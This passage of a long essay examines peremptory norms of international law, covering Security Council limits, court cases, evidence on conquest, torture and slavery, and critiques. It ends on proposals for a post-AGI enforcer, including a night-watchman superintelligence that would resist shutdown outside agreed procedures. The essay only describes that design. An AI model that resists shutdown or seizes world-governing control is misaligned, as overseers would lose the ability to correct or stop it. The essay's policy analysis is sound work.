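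Three permanent members still had doubts. Britain said that no state practice supported a right to refuse a binding resolution on these grounds. Russia warned that misreadings of the conclusion could undermine the Council's work, and the United States had earlier cautioned against general statements on the subject. These states have an obvious interest in the Council's freedom, but Britain was right that practice is thin. The better argument for conclusion 16 is one of principle. States created the Council by treaty, and a treaty cannot give it the power to override peremptory norms. Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and the Nordic countries are among the states that have spoken of such limits on the Council.

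### The Bosnian arms embargo

In September 1991 the Council banned arms deliveries to all of Yugoslavia. The embargo still covered Bosnia after it became independent in 1992. Bosnian Serb forces had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment, so the ban mainly hurt the government fighting them. Bosnia sued Yugoslavia for genocide at the ICJ in 1993, and argued in an urgent request that it must be able to obtain arms to defend its people.

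In the *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht* (1993), Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed for the case, reasoned that Article 103 could place a Council decision above a treaty but not above jus cogens. If the embargo was in effect making UN members assist a genocide, he thought it might have ceased to bind them. Even then, he doubted that they would have a duty to arm Bosnia. He also offered the more cautious option of bringing the problem to the Council's attention so that it could reconsider.

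The rest of the court did not adopt this reasoning and said it could not order interim measures against states outside the case. A draft Council resolution to exempt Bosnia from the arms embargo had already failed that June, with six votes in favour and nine abstentions. The embargo remained until the war ended in late 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys from Srebrenica.

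Lauterpacht's principle is now close to the ILC's position, but the case shows that it is hard to apply in time. In 2007 the ICJ found genocide proved only for the Srebrenica massacre, which took place nearly two years after Lauterpacht wrote. A government that defied the embargo in 1993 would have relied on a claim of genocide that the court later found unproven for that period.

### The Kadi cases

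In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda. States had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a hearing.

In 2005 the EU's lower court held that it could not generally review the UN Security Council's decisions, but could check whether they violated jus cogens. It found no violation, partly because the sanctions allowed exceptions for basic expenses. A Swiss court applied the same test in 2007 to the case of another listed man, Youssef Nada, who also lost.

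Kadi won on appeal in 2008 with a different argument. The EU's highest court reviewed the EU regulation instead of the Security Council's decision, and did not apply jus cogens. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him for violating the EU's own guarantees of a fair hearing, effective judicial review and property. The EU listed him again, and its courts annulled that listing too, with a final judgment in 2013. The Security Council's committee had removed him from its list in 2012.

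These judgments did not cancel any Council decision, and EU states still had duties to the UN. But they put pressure on the Council, which created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from the sanctions list. The judgments relied on ordinary constitutional rights, after the test based on peremptory norms had failed. A list of prohibitions that covers only the gravest wrongs gives little protection to someone whose bank account an international body freezes without a hearing.

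### Who could stop the Council?

No court has a general power to strike down a Security Council decision. The ICJ said in 1971 that it has no power of judicial review over UN bodies. It may consider a decision's validity if a case or a request for an advisory opinion raises the question, but an advisory opinion does not bind the Council.

Self-determination is currently the peremptory norm most likely to conflict with a Council resolution. In November 2025 the Council adopted resolution 2803 on Gaza by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution authorised a transitional administration called the Board of Peace, chaired by Donald Trump, and an international force to disarm Gaza and keep order (Southey 2025, *The Security Council as Architect?*). Just Security's *Follow the Law, Not the Plan* (2026) argues that a foreign-led government without formal Palestinian representation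 is hard to reconcile with the Palestinians' right to decide their own future. Sierra Leone, then a Council member, read the resolution as reaffirming that right. The Palestinian Authority supported the plan, though it is doubtful whether the Authority could validly consent for Gaza.

Conclusion 16 is of limited use here because it concerns obligations, and the resolution mostly authorises and invites states to act. A government that considers the plan unlawful can decline to take part. By May 2026, only five governments had reportedly pledged troops.

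A veto can also keep the Council from endorsing a possible violation. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty "the only feasible solution" for Western Sahara, as Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The draft would also have ended a UN mission created to help prepare a referendum there. The veto blocked the text even though Russia, given its conduct in Ukraine, probably did not act out of respect for self-determination.

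The other practical check on the Council is for states to refuse together to carry out its measures. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop enforcing the Council's flight ban on Libya unless the United States and Britain agreed to try two Libyan bombing suspects in a neutral country. The two governments agreed that August. The African governments did not rely on jus cogens, and they succeeded because dozens of them acted together.

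## Do the prohibitions change how states behave?

Courts and the Security Council seldom enforce the prohibitions against powerful states, but a rule can work if most governments follow it anyway. The evidence varies by norm. States seize much less territory than they did before 1945, and the ban on conquest is probably part of the reason. Legal ownership of people has disappeared, though tens of millions still work or live under coercion. The effect of the torture ban is the hardest to detect.

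Each prohibition binds all states, so researchers have no exempt states to use for comparison. Most studies instead compare different periods, or compare states that joined a treaty with states that did not.

### Conquest

The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro examined every known case since 1816 in which a state gained territory during a military conflict. They credit the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 with ending the right of conquest. Their figures come from Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked* and are converted from square miles.

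| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests | One every 10 months | One every four years |
| Territory taken per year | 295,000 sq km | 15,000 sq km |
| A state's chance of suffering a conquest in a given year | 1.33% | 0.17% |

Dividing the area by the number of conquests suggests that the average conquest also shrank by about three-quarters.

States made many conquests between 1929 and 1948, but almost all were later reversed. Hathaway and Shapiro stress that the Allies undid seizures going back to 1928, not only those made after war broke out in 1939. China got Manchuria back, for example, and Ethiopia regained its independence from Italy. This fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the victors took away the losers' gains. The Soviet Union, which was on the winning side, kept much of what it had seized.

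1928 is also a doubtful turning point. According to *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, states claimed only some 2,850 square kilometres by force worldwide in the seven years before the pact. Conquest was therefore already rare in the 1920s, and became common again soon after the pact, when Japan, Italy and Germany expanded. The lasting decline began around 1945.

Counting only completed conquests leaves out failed attempts, but the political scientist Dan Altman collected data on both. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he found that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had suggested, while attempts to conquer whole states became less common. Governments now tend to seize a small area quickly and hope that the victim will not go to war over it. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 175 attempts between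 1918 and 2024.

*The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) brings together several of these datasets. About 60 percent of conquest attempts after 1980 targeted unpopulated territory, up from 28 percent before. The share aimed at undefended territory rose almost as much. The size of the overall decline depends heavily on how conflicts are coded. One study found that only 27 percent of territorial conflicts between 1951 and 2000 ended with land changing hands, compared with at least 67 percent in earlier periods. When Altman applied consistent criteria, the figure for 1951–2000 rose to 59 percent.

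Altman concludes that states mainly avoid actions likely to start a war, and are less reluctant to take land as such. If a norm against changing borders by force were the main constraint, small seizures should have declined too. O'Mahoney thinks a broader norm changed. War stopped being a legitimate way to settle disputes, so governments try not to look as if they are waging one. They have stopped declaring war, and only 15 percent of wars between states since 1950 have ended in a peace treaty, compared with more than 70 percent before. It is hard to tell from the data whether governments fear war itself or being blamed for it.

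Whole states have also become less likely to be taken over. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a "state death" when a country formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, this happened on average once every three years, although the world had only about a third as many states as today. Since then it has been rare. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 lasted only months. By Fazal's definition, the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq also caused state deaths, even though the United States did not change either country's borders.

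### Deterrence, trade or American power?

Several other things changed at about the same time as the law. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous. Trade let states get resources without conquest. The United States, which wanted little new territory, became strong enough to oppose other countries' conquests.

Hathaway and Shapiro reply that some of these explanations depend on the ban. Trade is more attractive than conquest partly because other governments will not recognise a conqueror's title. This argument is good for trade but weaker for nuclear weapons, which would deter an invader even if conquest were legal. American power is hard to separate from the ban, because the United States used some of that power to enforce it, most clearly in Kuwait.

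In *How States Die*, Lemke counts as states both recognised countries and "territorial contenders", groups that govern a populated territory without diplomatic recognition. One chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), looks only at the developing world. It finds that state death became less likely there after 1945 only for the territorial contenders, which the norm is not supposed to protect. The familiar decline in deaths of recognised states did not appear once he left out the developed world. This pattern is easier to explain if alliances and nuclear weapons protected the richer states than if the protection came from a norm that is supposed to cover every state equally.

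Evidence from Latin America suggests the opposite. Governments there settled most of their border disputes by the 1930s, before nuclear weapons existed, and none of the settled borders came back into dispute during the Second World War. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, estimates that 80 percent of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. New disputes between such neighbours are very rare. Law may have mattered most while borders were being settled, and many borders might now survive even if the law weakened.

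The studies cannot reliably separate these causes, because most of them arrived together and there is only one international system to observe. The most reasonable reading is that the ban contributed to the decline but probably would not have caused it alone. If the United States stops defending other countries' borders, the next few decades will provide a better test of the ban's effect.

### Torture

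Researchers can at least compare torture in states that are parties to the Convention against Torture with torture in other states. Hathaway (2002) did this in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, as part of a study of 166 countries. Her assistants read the US State Department's human rights reports for 1985 to 1998 and scored each country's torture each year from 1 (little or none) to 5 (widespread or routine). Parties averaged almost the same score as other states (2.70 and 2.76).

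States that had also let other parties bring complaints against them to the convention's committee scored much better, at 2.06 compared with 2.85 for the rest (lower is better). But governments that torture have an obvious reason not to accept complaints, so the gap may only reflect which states chose to accept them.

Hathaway then allowed for factors such as wealth, war and democracy. Across the human rights treaties she studied, countries that had ratified often had worse practices than those factors would suggest, though full democracies were an exception. She suggested that joining a treaty can earn a government praise and reduce the pressure on it to change. She did not claim that treaties cause abuse, because abusive governments may be more inclined to join, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined.

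The political scientist Christopher Fariss thinks the scores are misleading. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, he argues that monitors such as Amnesty International and the State Department now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. Police brutality, for example, hardly appeared in the reports a few decades ago. A country whose police beat as many prisoners in 2005 as in 1985 could therefore get a worse score in 2005.

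His statistical model allows the standard behind these reports to change over time. It uses records of mass killings as a fixed point because he considers them more consistent. After this correction, respect for human rights improves over the decades, and countries that joined the torture convention do better than those that did not.

The fixed point is also the model's main weakness. If governments kill fewer people in massacres but torture as many prisoners as before, the model could wrongly show a decline in torture. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov questioned whether mass killings belong in the same measure as other abuses, and whether the monitors' standard had changed at all. Fariss defended his approach in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019). He is probably right that monitors have become stricter, but it is hard to establish by how much. Even a link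 between joining the treaty and less torture would not show that the treaty caused the improvement, because a government may join after it has already decided to stop torturing people.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, point to evidence that human rights law works best in democracies and in countries with active civil society groups, and may fail with the worst abusers. Domestic courts are a likely reason, since a victim can use a treaty only if a judge is willing to rule against the government. Courts also affect the decision to join, which complicates comparisons between states that join and states that don't. Effective courts make it risky to join and then torture, while a dictator with obedient judges can sign at little risk, so Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, treat joining and complying as a single decision.

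All these studies measure the effect of joining a treaty. The peremptory ban on torture also binds states that never joined, so its effect could be larger or smaller, and nobody has found a good way to measure it.

### Slavery

No country's law now lets one person own another. Mauritania was the last to abolish slavery, in 1981, and made it a crime only in 2007. In 2020 Jean Allain and Katarina Schwarz reported that 94 countries still had no criminal law specifically against slavery, though prosecutors there may be able to use laws on kidnapping or trafficking.

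In 2022 the International Labour Organization, the International Organization for Migration and the campaign group Walk Free estimated that 49.6 million people were in "modern slavery" on any given day in 2021:

- 17.3 million did forced labour for private employers in industries such as farming, construction and domestic work.
- 6.3 million were in forced commercial sexual exploitation.
- 3.9 million did labour imposed by states, for example through abuse of prison labour.
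- 22 million were in forced marriages.

Forced labour here means work that someone did not freely agree to and does under threat of a penalty, such as losing unpaid wages. The marriage figure covers people who married without consenting, but not every child marriage. The estimates rely largely on household surveys, which probably miss many victims.

Many of these people are not slaves under the 1926 convention's ownership test, so the total of 49.6 million is not a count of the slavery ban's failures. The same organisations' figure for 2016 was 40.3 million, but better data may account for some of the increase, so the totals are also a poor guide to trends.

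In 1860 almost 4 million people in the United States, about one in eight of the population, were legally enslaved, and courts and police helped owners recover those who escaped. Abolition ended this state support, which is probably the clearest change in state behavior associated with any norm on the list. But most countries had abolished slavery before the 1926 Slavery Convention, so national laws and British pressure deserve more of the credit than the international ban.

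### How an excuse can support a rule

Governments that use force nearly always offer a legal justification. In its 1986 ruling against the United States over Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception, whether or not the exception applies. Such appeals therefore count as evidence that states accept the rule as law.

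The excuses governments give also have practical effects. A government that claims self-defence invites others to ask who attacked it, and will find it harder to object when a rival demands proof of the attack. O'Mahoney cites a finding that 47 percent of participants in wars since 1945 sought the Security Council's authorisation, formally claimed self-defence, or both.

The argument is weaker when the excuse is plainly false and the government makes little effort to prove it, or when an exception grows to cover almost any war, which was Borchard's complaint about the 1928 pact. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, accept that justifications show the law's influence but warn that bad ones weaken it over time. Other governments' responses matter at least as much. Rejecting a false claim of self-defence keeps the exception within its existing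 limits, but if other governments accept the claim or say nothing, the next government can rely on it.

Fazal (2025) suggests in *Conquests Are Back* that the norm against conquest will have died when states stop invoking it and stop rationalising their violations of it.

### The wars since 2022

None of the governments below openly rejected the rule against using force. Most claimed an exception to it, while Rwanda disputed the facts and the United States put its raid on Venezuela in a different legal category.

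| Use of force | Justification | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in Ukraine, from February 2022 | Self-defence, and preventing genocide | Condemnation by a large majority of states; sanctions, and arms for Ukraine |
| Rwanda in eastern Congo, early 2025 | Denied backing the M23 rebels and spoke of defensive measures | The Security Council unanimously called on its forces to withdraw |
| Israel and the United States in Iran, June 2025 | Self-defence against Iran's nuclear programme | Many states objected; the Council took no action |
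| United States in Venezuela, January 2026 | A law enforcement operation to arrest President Nicolás Maduro | Many states objected; the Council took no action |
| Israel and the United States in Iran, from February 2026 | Removing imminent threats | The Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, but not the strikes that began the war |

Russia tried to make its conduct in Ukraine look lawful. It called the invasion a "special military operation" and justified annexing four Ukrainian regions by citing referendums rather than a right of conquest. Few governments believed these claims. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5 in March 2022 and rejected the annexations by 143 to 5 that October. Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, explained that African states had kept the borders they inherited "not because our borders satisfied us", but for the sake of peace.

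Support has since fallen. In February 2025 an Assembly resolution backing Ukraine's territorial integrity passed by 93 votes to 18, with the United States and Russia both voting against it. A similar text a year later got 107 votes. The wording varied, so these votes are only a rough measure of opinion. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that many countries accuse the United States of a double standard because of Iraq. Most states never joined the sanctions, and China and India kept buying Russian oil, but hardly any government has recognised the annexations.

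The attacks on Iran put more strain on the self-defence exception. Many lawyers would extend it to cover an armed attack that is about to happen, as well as one that has begun. In June 2025 Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence agencies had said in March that it was not building one. If a state can go to war over a weapon that a rival might build later, the exception has few limits. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, nevertheless praised Israel for doing the "dirty work". Such reactions weaken the ban on force more than the excuse of self-defence does, because they come from governments that usually defend the ban.

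The Venezuelan case is arguably worse. American forces bombed targets around Caracas, killed dozens of people and flew Maduro to New York for trial. The US government called this law enforcement, but the UN Charter has no exception for using military force to arrest people in another state. A few days later President Trump told the New York Times, "I don't need international law." He qualified the remark in the same interview, and his diplomats kept making legal arguments, so the United States has not quite met Fazal's condition. A 2026 commentary by IAI, an Italian research institute, describes a wider pattern in which democracies increasingly justify force on grounds that contradict the order they helped to build.

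States have followed the prohibition on taking territory more consistently than the wider ban on force. Trump refused for months to rule out taking Greenland from Denmark by force, and in January 2026 he threatened tariffs on European countries that had sent troops there. Later that month he said he would not use force. The governments defending Greenland belonged to a powerful alliance and trading bloc, so this case shows little about what would happen to a weaker country.

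Ukraine's occupied regions are a harder test of the norm against conquest. An American peace plan in November 2025 proposed recognising Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as "de facto" Russian. A ceasefire could leave Russia in control without anyone accepting its title, as happened for decades with the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Formal recognition would harm the norm more, because other governments would be treating a conquest as lawful.

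## Is the concept too vague, or a cover for power?

A government can obey the ban on slavery whether or not lawyers class the ban as peremptory. Critics have attacked this extra rank since the 1960s as vague, useless, unfair to states that disagree, and easy for the powerful to exploit. Two objections would defeat the concept if they succeeded, but neither is persuasive. One is that peremptory norms need a world authority behind them, and the other is that nothing should bind a state without its consent. The other criticisms mostly show what the concept cannot do and how people misuse it.

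### Does anything fix the list?

Georg Schwarzenberger, a law professor in London, argued in a 1965 article that a legal system can have peremptory rules only if a central authority is strong enough to impose them, and that the society of states had no such authority. *Divisive Jus Cogens Reloaded* (Arcari 2024) lists the article as a classic refutation of the concept. But the same reasoning would also rule out ordinary treaties and customary rules, which have no central enforcer either. Peremptory rank limits what states can lawfully agree to do, even if nobody punishes the states that ignore it.

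The American law professor Anthony D'Amato made a more damaging complaint in *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's Jus Cogens!*, first published in 1990. He doubted that anyone could conceive of a workable theory of jus cogens, which would have to explain what peremptory norms are for, how they arise, and how states can change them. Tladi, in *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms*, quotes his remark that any writer can "christen any ordinary norm" as jus cogens and so give it magical power.

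Lawyers have counted different rules as peremptory. *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (Weil, 1983) cites in its notes one lawyer who included rules against terrorism and hostage-taking, another who included states' sovereignty over their natural resources, and a third who included the inviolability of diplomats. An influential American summary of foreign relations law, reproduced in *YJIL Symposium* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2009), lists the prohibition of prolonged arbitrary detention as peremptory but not self-determination.

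Lawyers disagree even about the authority for treating the ban on force as peremptory. Dinah Shelton denied that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) confirmed this status in 1986. Orakhelashvili (2009), in *YJIL Symposium*, replies that the court used the ban's peremptory status as evidence that the ban was customary law, and so must have accepted that status. Shelton's reading seems at least as plausible, since a court can cite an opinion as evidence of what lawyers and governments think without adopting it.

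The International Law Commission (ILC) has now answered D'Amato's question about how peremptory norms arise with a two-step test, but it did not apply the test to its own list. Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2021) sensibly suggests testing a few norms thoroughly instead of copying eight from earlier work. That would show how much evidence is enough. Many cases would remain doubtful, as they do in ordinary customary law.

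D'Amato's question about change is harder. Only a later peremptory norm can modify an existing one, but a treaty that permitted what the existing norm forbids would be void, and any practice that followed the treaty would be unlawful. States would have to change their shared view of the law before they could lawfully act on the new one. Tladi, in *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law*, defends some resistance to change, arguing that fundamental principles give a legal system its character. This is a good reason to make the ban on slavery hard to repeal, and also a reason not to add a norm until states are very sure of it.

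### A rule against treaties nobody signs

Tladi recalls that lawyers have often compared jus cogens to a car stuck in a garage. Governments rarely need a treaty to commit genocide, so a rule that voids such treaties seldom applies.

In 2019 a court in Trapani, Sicily, issued what Arcari describes as one of the few rulings to apply Article 53 of the Vienna Convention. A tugboat, the *Vos Thalassa*, had rescued migrants off Libya and was taking them back towards the Libyan coastguard when some of them threatened the crew, who turned north. The judge acquitted two of the migrants because they had acted in self-defence against being returned to Libya. He held that Italy's 2017 migration agreement with Libya could not justify their return, because the agreement conflicted with a peremptory ban on sending people back to danger. An appeal court convicted the two men, but Italy's highest court acquitted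 them in 2021.

The Trapani case shows that Article 53 can affect people who have never heard of it. It also supports the complaint that the concept is vague, because the norm the judge relied on is not on the ILC's list.

A peace treaty between Russia and Ukraine would be a much bigger test. Felix Herbert argues in *Territorial Concessions to the Aggressor* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that jus cogens would not void a treaty in which Ukraine agreed to cede territory. On his reading, a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm only if carrying out the treaty could violate the norm. Ceding land would leave Russia's invasion as illegal as before, and the ban on annexation forbids taking land by force, not receiving it by treaty.

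Other lawyers think a treaty also conflicts with a peremptory norm if it undermines the norm's purpose, as rewarding an invader arguably does. EJIL: Talk!'s *Red lines in a grey zone* finds the narrower reading more plausible, but accepts that some treaty terms might conflict with self-determination.

If the narrower reading is right, the main obstacle becomes Article 52, which voids treaties obtained by unlawful force. But no state has used it to invalidate a peace treaty since the Vienna Convention. Some lawyers would also apply it only if the victim was too powerless to refuse, and Ukraine has already refused some terms. The choice of article matters because the UN Security Council cannot override a peremptory norm but might be able to validate a treaty that is void only under Article 52.

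The best case for calling the concept redundant is that Article 53 may not stop a conqueror from keeping land that the victim signs away. If it does not, it adds little in a situation where a treaty would be useful to an aggressor.

Peremptory rank still matters outside treaty law. South Africa's government protested for decades that apartheid was its own affair. If the ban on racial discrimination were only ordinary custom, South Africa could have argued that it was exempt because it had persistently objected. Peremptory rank rules out that argument, along with the plea of necessity. The redundancy criticism therefore shows that Article 53 is not a major restraint on governments, but it does not show that the concept of a peremptory norm is redundant.

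### Binding states that never agreed

Prosper Weil, a French international lawyer, thought that ranking some norms above others would damage the whole legal system. Tasioulas (1996), in *In Defence of Relative Normativity*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. International law exists to let states with very different beliefs coexist and cooperate.
2. It can do this only if its rules come from the states' own consent, and if lawyers can identify the rules without judging how valuable they are.
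3. Ranking norms by their importance to the international community requires such judgments, which makes the law uncertain.
4. The states that make the judgments can then impose their values on everyone else.

Weil expected this power to fall to "a de facto oligarchy" of the strongest or most numerous states (quoted in Knop 2020, *Introduction to the Symposium on Prosper Weil*). One of his examples was the General Assembly's 1960 resolution on decolonisation. He wrote that the international community seemed to treat the resolution's provisions as peremptory, even though France did not accept them as ordinary law.

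The American scholar Richard Falk dismissed Weil's article as "a slightly hysterical effort to stop the world from changing". Tasioulas gives it a fairer hearing, but objects that Weil assumes the older law achieved coexistence and cooperation because it avoided value judgments. History gives little support to this assumption. The older law allowed states to start wars and did not require the consent of colonised peoples, so a system that respected the equal consent of states could still treat most of the world's people as inferior.

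Pierre-Marie Dupuy, Weil's former student, replies that states can also consent to create a community with the power to bind them. This is a good answer for the states that joined the Vienna Convention, but it doesn't explain why peremptory norms bind those that didn't join, such as France and the United States.

Weil's warning about hidden value judgments is still useful. In *Prosper Weil and the Mask of Classicism* (2020), Tasioulas complains that lawyers often claim only to report what states do, when they have given extra weight to rules they consider important. He wants them to admit this and defend the judgment openly, partly because authoritarian governments could otherwise exploit the same method.

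### Four foundations, two norms

Lawyers have offered several explanations of why peremptory norms bind everyone. The oldest is natural law, the view that some moral rules bind states whether or not they agree. The Austrian lawyer Alfred Verdross argued in 1937 that a treaty is void if it prevents a state from performing basic moral tasks, such as keeping order and caring for its people. But he also appealed to an "ethical minimum" that all states recognised, so his theory relied partly on agreement. Armenia took a purer natural-law position in the General Assembly's debate on the ILC's conclusions. Tladi reports that it said these norms were founded on moral law, not state practice.

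The ILC relies on acceptance by states instead. This makes the list easier to check, but Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a theory based on consent cannot explain why a very large majority may bind a state that refuses.

Orakhelashvili compares jus cogens to public policy in national law, which can make a contract unenforceable whatever the parties want. He looks for the international community's position in worldwide treaties, UN resolutions and the opinions of treaty bodies, and gives less weight to the practice of individual states. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that public policy is just as vague as jus cogens, so it cannot explain which norms qualify. To sceptics, judges seem to appeal to public policy when the law does not settle a case.

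Their own theory treats the state as a fiduciary, someone who holds power over others and must use it for their benefit. They start from Immanuel Kant's argument that parents owe a child care because they brought it into the world without its consent. States similarly hold powers over people who cannot exercise those powers themselves. A state must therefore treat everyone under its power as equally capable of having rights. A norm is peremptory if it meets several general conditions, such as clarity and fairness, and is indispensable either to people's basic and equal security or to the rule of law.

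The table compares what each theory implies for slavery and self-determination.

| Foundation | Slavery | Self-determination | Effect on the rest of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | Banned, because it denies a person's moral worth | A strong case against foreign domination | Depends on the moral theory |
| Consent of states | Banned, because no state claims a right to allow it | Probably included for colonial rule and foreign occupation | Excludes whatever states have not accepted as peremptory |
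| Public order | Banned, as contrary to the community's basic policy | Included | Could add fair trial and freedom from arbitrary detention |
| Fiduciary duty | Banned, because the state must treat everyone as able to hold rights | Included, at least against foreign rule | Adds a ban on public corruption and leaves out piracy |

All four theories ban slavery today, but for centuries natural law did not stop European lawyers from treating slavery as lawful.

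Whether self-determination is a peremptory norm depends more on which theory one accepts. Under the consent theory, the evidence is fairly good but incomplete. Tladi, writing as an ICJ judge in 2024, counted only five of 86 governments that had questioned the norm's rank when commenting on the ILC's conclusions: Britain, Estonia, Israel, Morocco and the United States. Arcari doubts that the majority is representative enough without them. He also objects that the court called the norm peremptory only in cases of foreign occupation, which fits badly with the idea that peremptory norms are universal.

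The fiduciary theory gives a more definite answer. A state that subjects another people by force fails to treat them as moral equals, and self-rule is the best protection for their freedom. Criddle and Fox-Decent use the same reasoning to answer Orakhelashvili's objection that a theory about a state's duties to its own people cannot explain the ban on aggression. The reply works for conquest, but less well for a brief attack on another country's warships, which is an unlawful use of force even though it brings no one under the attacker's rule.

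None of the theories clearly defines a "people" or settles when a region may secede. But all support the ban on slavery and the core of self-determination, so lawyers can accept these norms without first agreeing on why they bind. The choice of theory matters much more for proposed norms such as a ban on corruption, where the fiduciary argument may be attractive but states have not accepted the ban as peremptory.

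### A weapon for the weak or the strong?

The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi argues that claims about universal values always come from someone with a particular position, and can present that person's preferences as everyone's. Scholars in the Third World Approaches to International Law movement add a historical argument. Antony Anghie, for example, traces basic legal doctrines to the encounter between European empires and the peoples they colonised. The historian Perry Anderson goes further. In a passage quoted by New Left Review's *The Laws That Rule Us*, he calls international law "neither truthfully international nor genuinely law". He thinks the most powerful states dictate its content.

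Strong states have used both test norms as a cover for power. European governments presented their conquest of Africa partly as a campaign against the slave trade, and Italy cited slavery in Ethiopia to justify invading it in 1935. *Self-Determination as a Pretext for Annexation* (2026) traces similar abuse of self-determination from Nazi Germany to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and American ambitions in Greenland and Canada.

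Italy's argument was bad because a ban on slavery, though right, does not entitle one state to conquer another. The list also prohibits aggression, which is part of the answer to such arguments.

Defenders reply that jus cogens helps weak states constrain powerful ones, and the history of the list is good evidence for this. Developing and communist states pushed hardest for it at Vienna. Tladi names the United States and Israel as the biggest critics of the ILC's project, and several permanent members of the Security Council resisted the idea that the norms limit the Council. Powerful states would have less reason to object to a concept that mainly served them. Even Weil, who worried about an oligarchy, was partly worried about the new majority of developing countries.

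But weak states and weak peoples can have opposing interests. Morocco and Cameroon are not great powers, yet they opposed listing self-determination, which people under their control invoke against them. A peremptory norm is also of limited use when no court has jurisdiction, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda.

The charge that jus cogens serves powerful states is most convincing when it concerns the prohibitions states left out. At the Vienna conference, nineteen developing states proposed that economic or political pressure, as well as military force, should make a treaty void. Western governments opposed this, and the conference adopted only a declaration condemning such pressure. The ILC's list has no norm against economic coercion either, and it does not include sovereignty over natural resources, which many developing countries considered essential to real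 independence. Selective prosecution is further evidence that power affects how the prohibitions work. These are good reasons to question the omissions and the choice of defendants, but not reasons for weaker states to want the ban on aggression or slavery reduced to an ordinary rule.

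## Where does the precedent break down for an enforcer after AGI?

Nobody has ever enforced the peremptory norms reliably, and states have grown used to that. They have left definitions loose, argued over single cases for years, and accepted the prohibitions while keeping armies that could resist anyone who misapplied them. A minimal enforcer would remove this leeway. The legal record is therefore a fairly good guide to which prohibitions states will accept, but a poor one to what would happen if somebody enforced them almost every time.

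### What people have proposed

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It could also be a superintelligent machine, far more capable than any person, that people would barely notice because it acted only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security. This machine broadly matches the minimal enforcer, except that Bostrom doesn't give it a list of prohibitions to enforce.

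Bostrom thought a singleton might be permanently stable. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued this in more detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Human institutions drift because people die, change their minds and misread instructions. AGI could preserve a detailed statement of goals without copying errors, and institutions run by AGI could pursue those goals for millions of years or more. If they are right, a list of prohibitions that diplomats negotiate in one decade could last longer than any past legal code.

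The most specific mandate comes from a 2025 post, *A night-watchman ASI (artificial superintelligence) as a first step toward a great future*. The United States and China, or some other coalition, would build a system to keep the peace. It would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary murders to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, for example, it would tell Russia that the attack was bound to fail. If Russia attacked anyway, the system would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also vet or prevent rival superintelligences, and resist any attempt to shut it down outside the agreed procedures. The post presents this as a transitional arrangement that a consensus of the major powers could amend or end.

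Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan's rules for settling space forbid slavery and torture. According to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan's long-term aim is to hand control to AIs that people are fairly sure care about human interests, which is a much larger role than that of a minimal enforcer.

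In August, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) developed a suggestion from the same plan, that every probe sent to colonise another star should carry an enforcer. These enforcers would apply a universal code of three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves. Part of the reasoning also applies on Earth. Punishment is useless against an act that destroys everyone who could punish it, so the enforcer has to prevent it.

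Both nightwatchman proposals take their name from Robert Nozick's minimal state, and the 2025 post also borrows from the US Constitution. Neither mentions jus cogens, so the comparison below is an inference from the legal record. Some of the replies come from the proposals, and others are ones their supporters could make. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) assesses a "bounded superintelligent authority" partly through the fiduciary theory that Criddle and Fox-Decent use to explain peremptory norms. He finds that theory the most favorable to such an authority, but it requires that people be able to revoke the arrangement.

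### Red lines, and the dispute over handing over decisions

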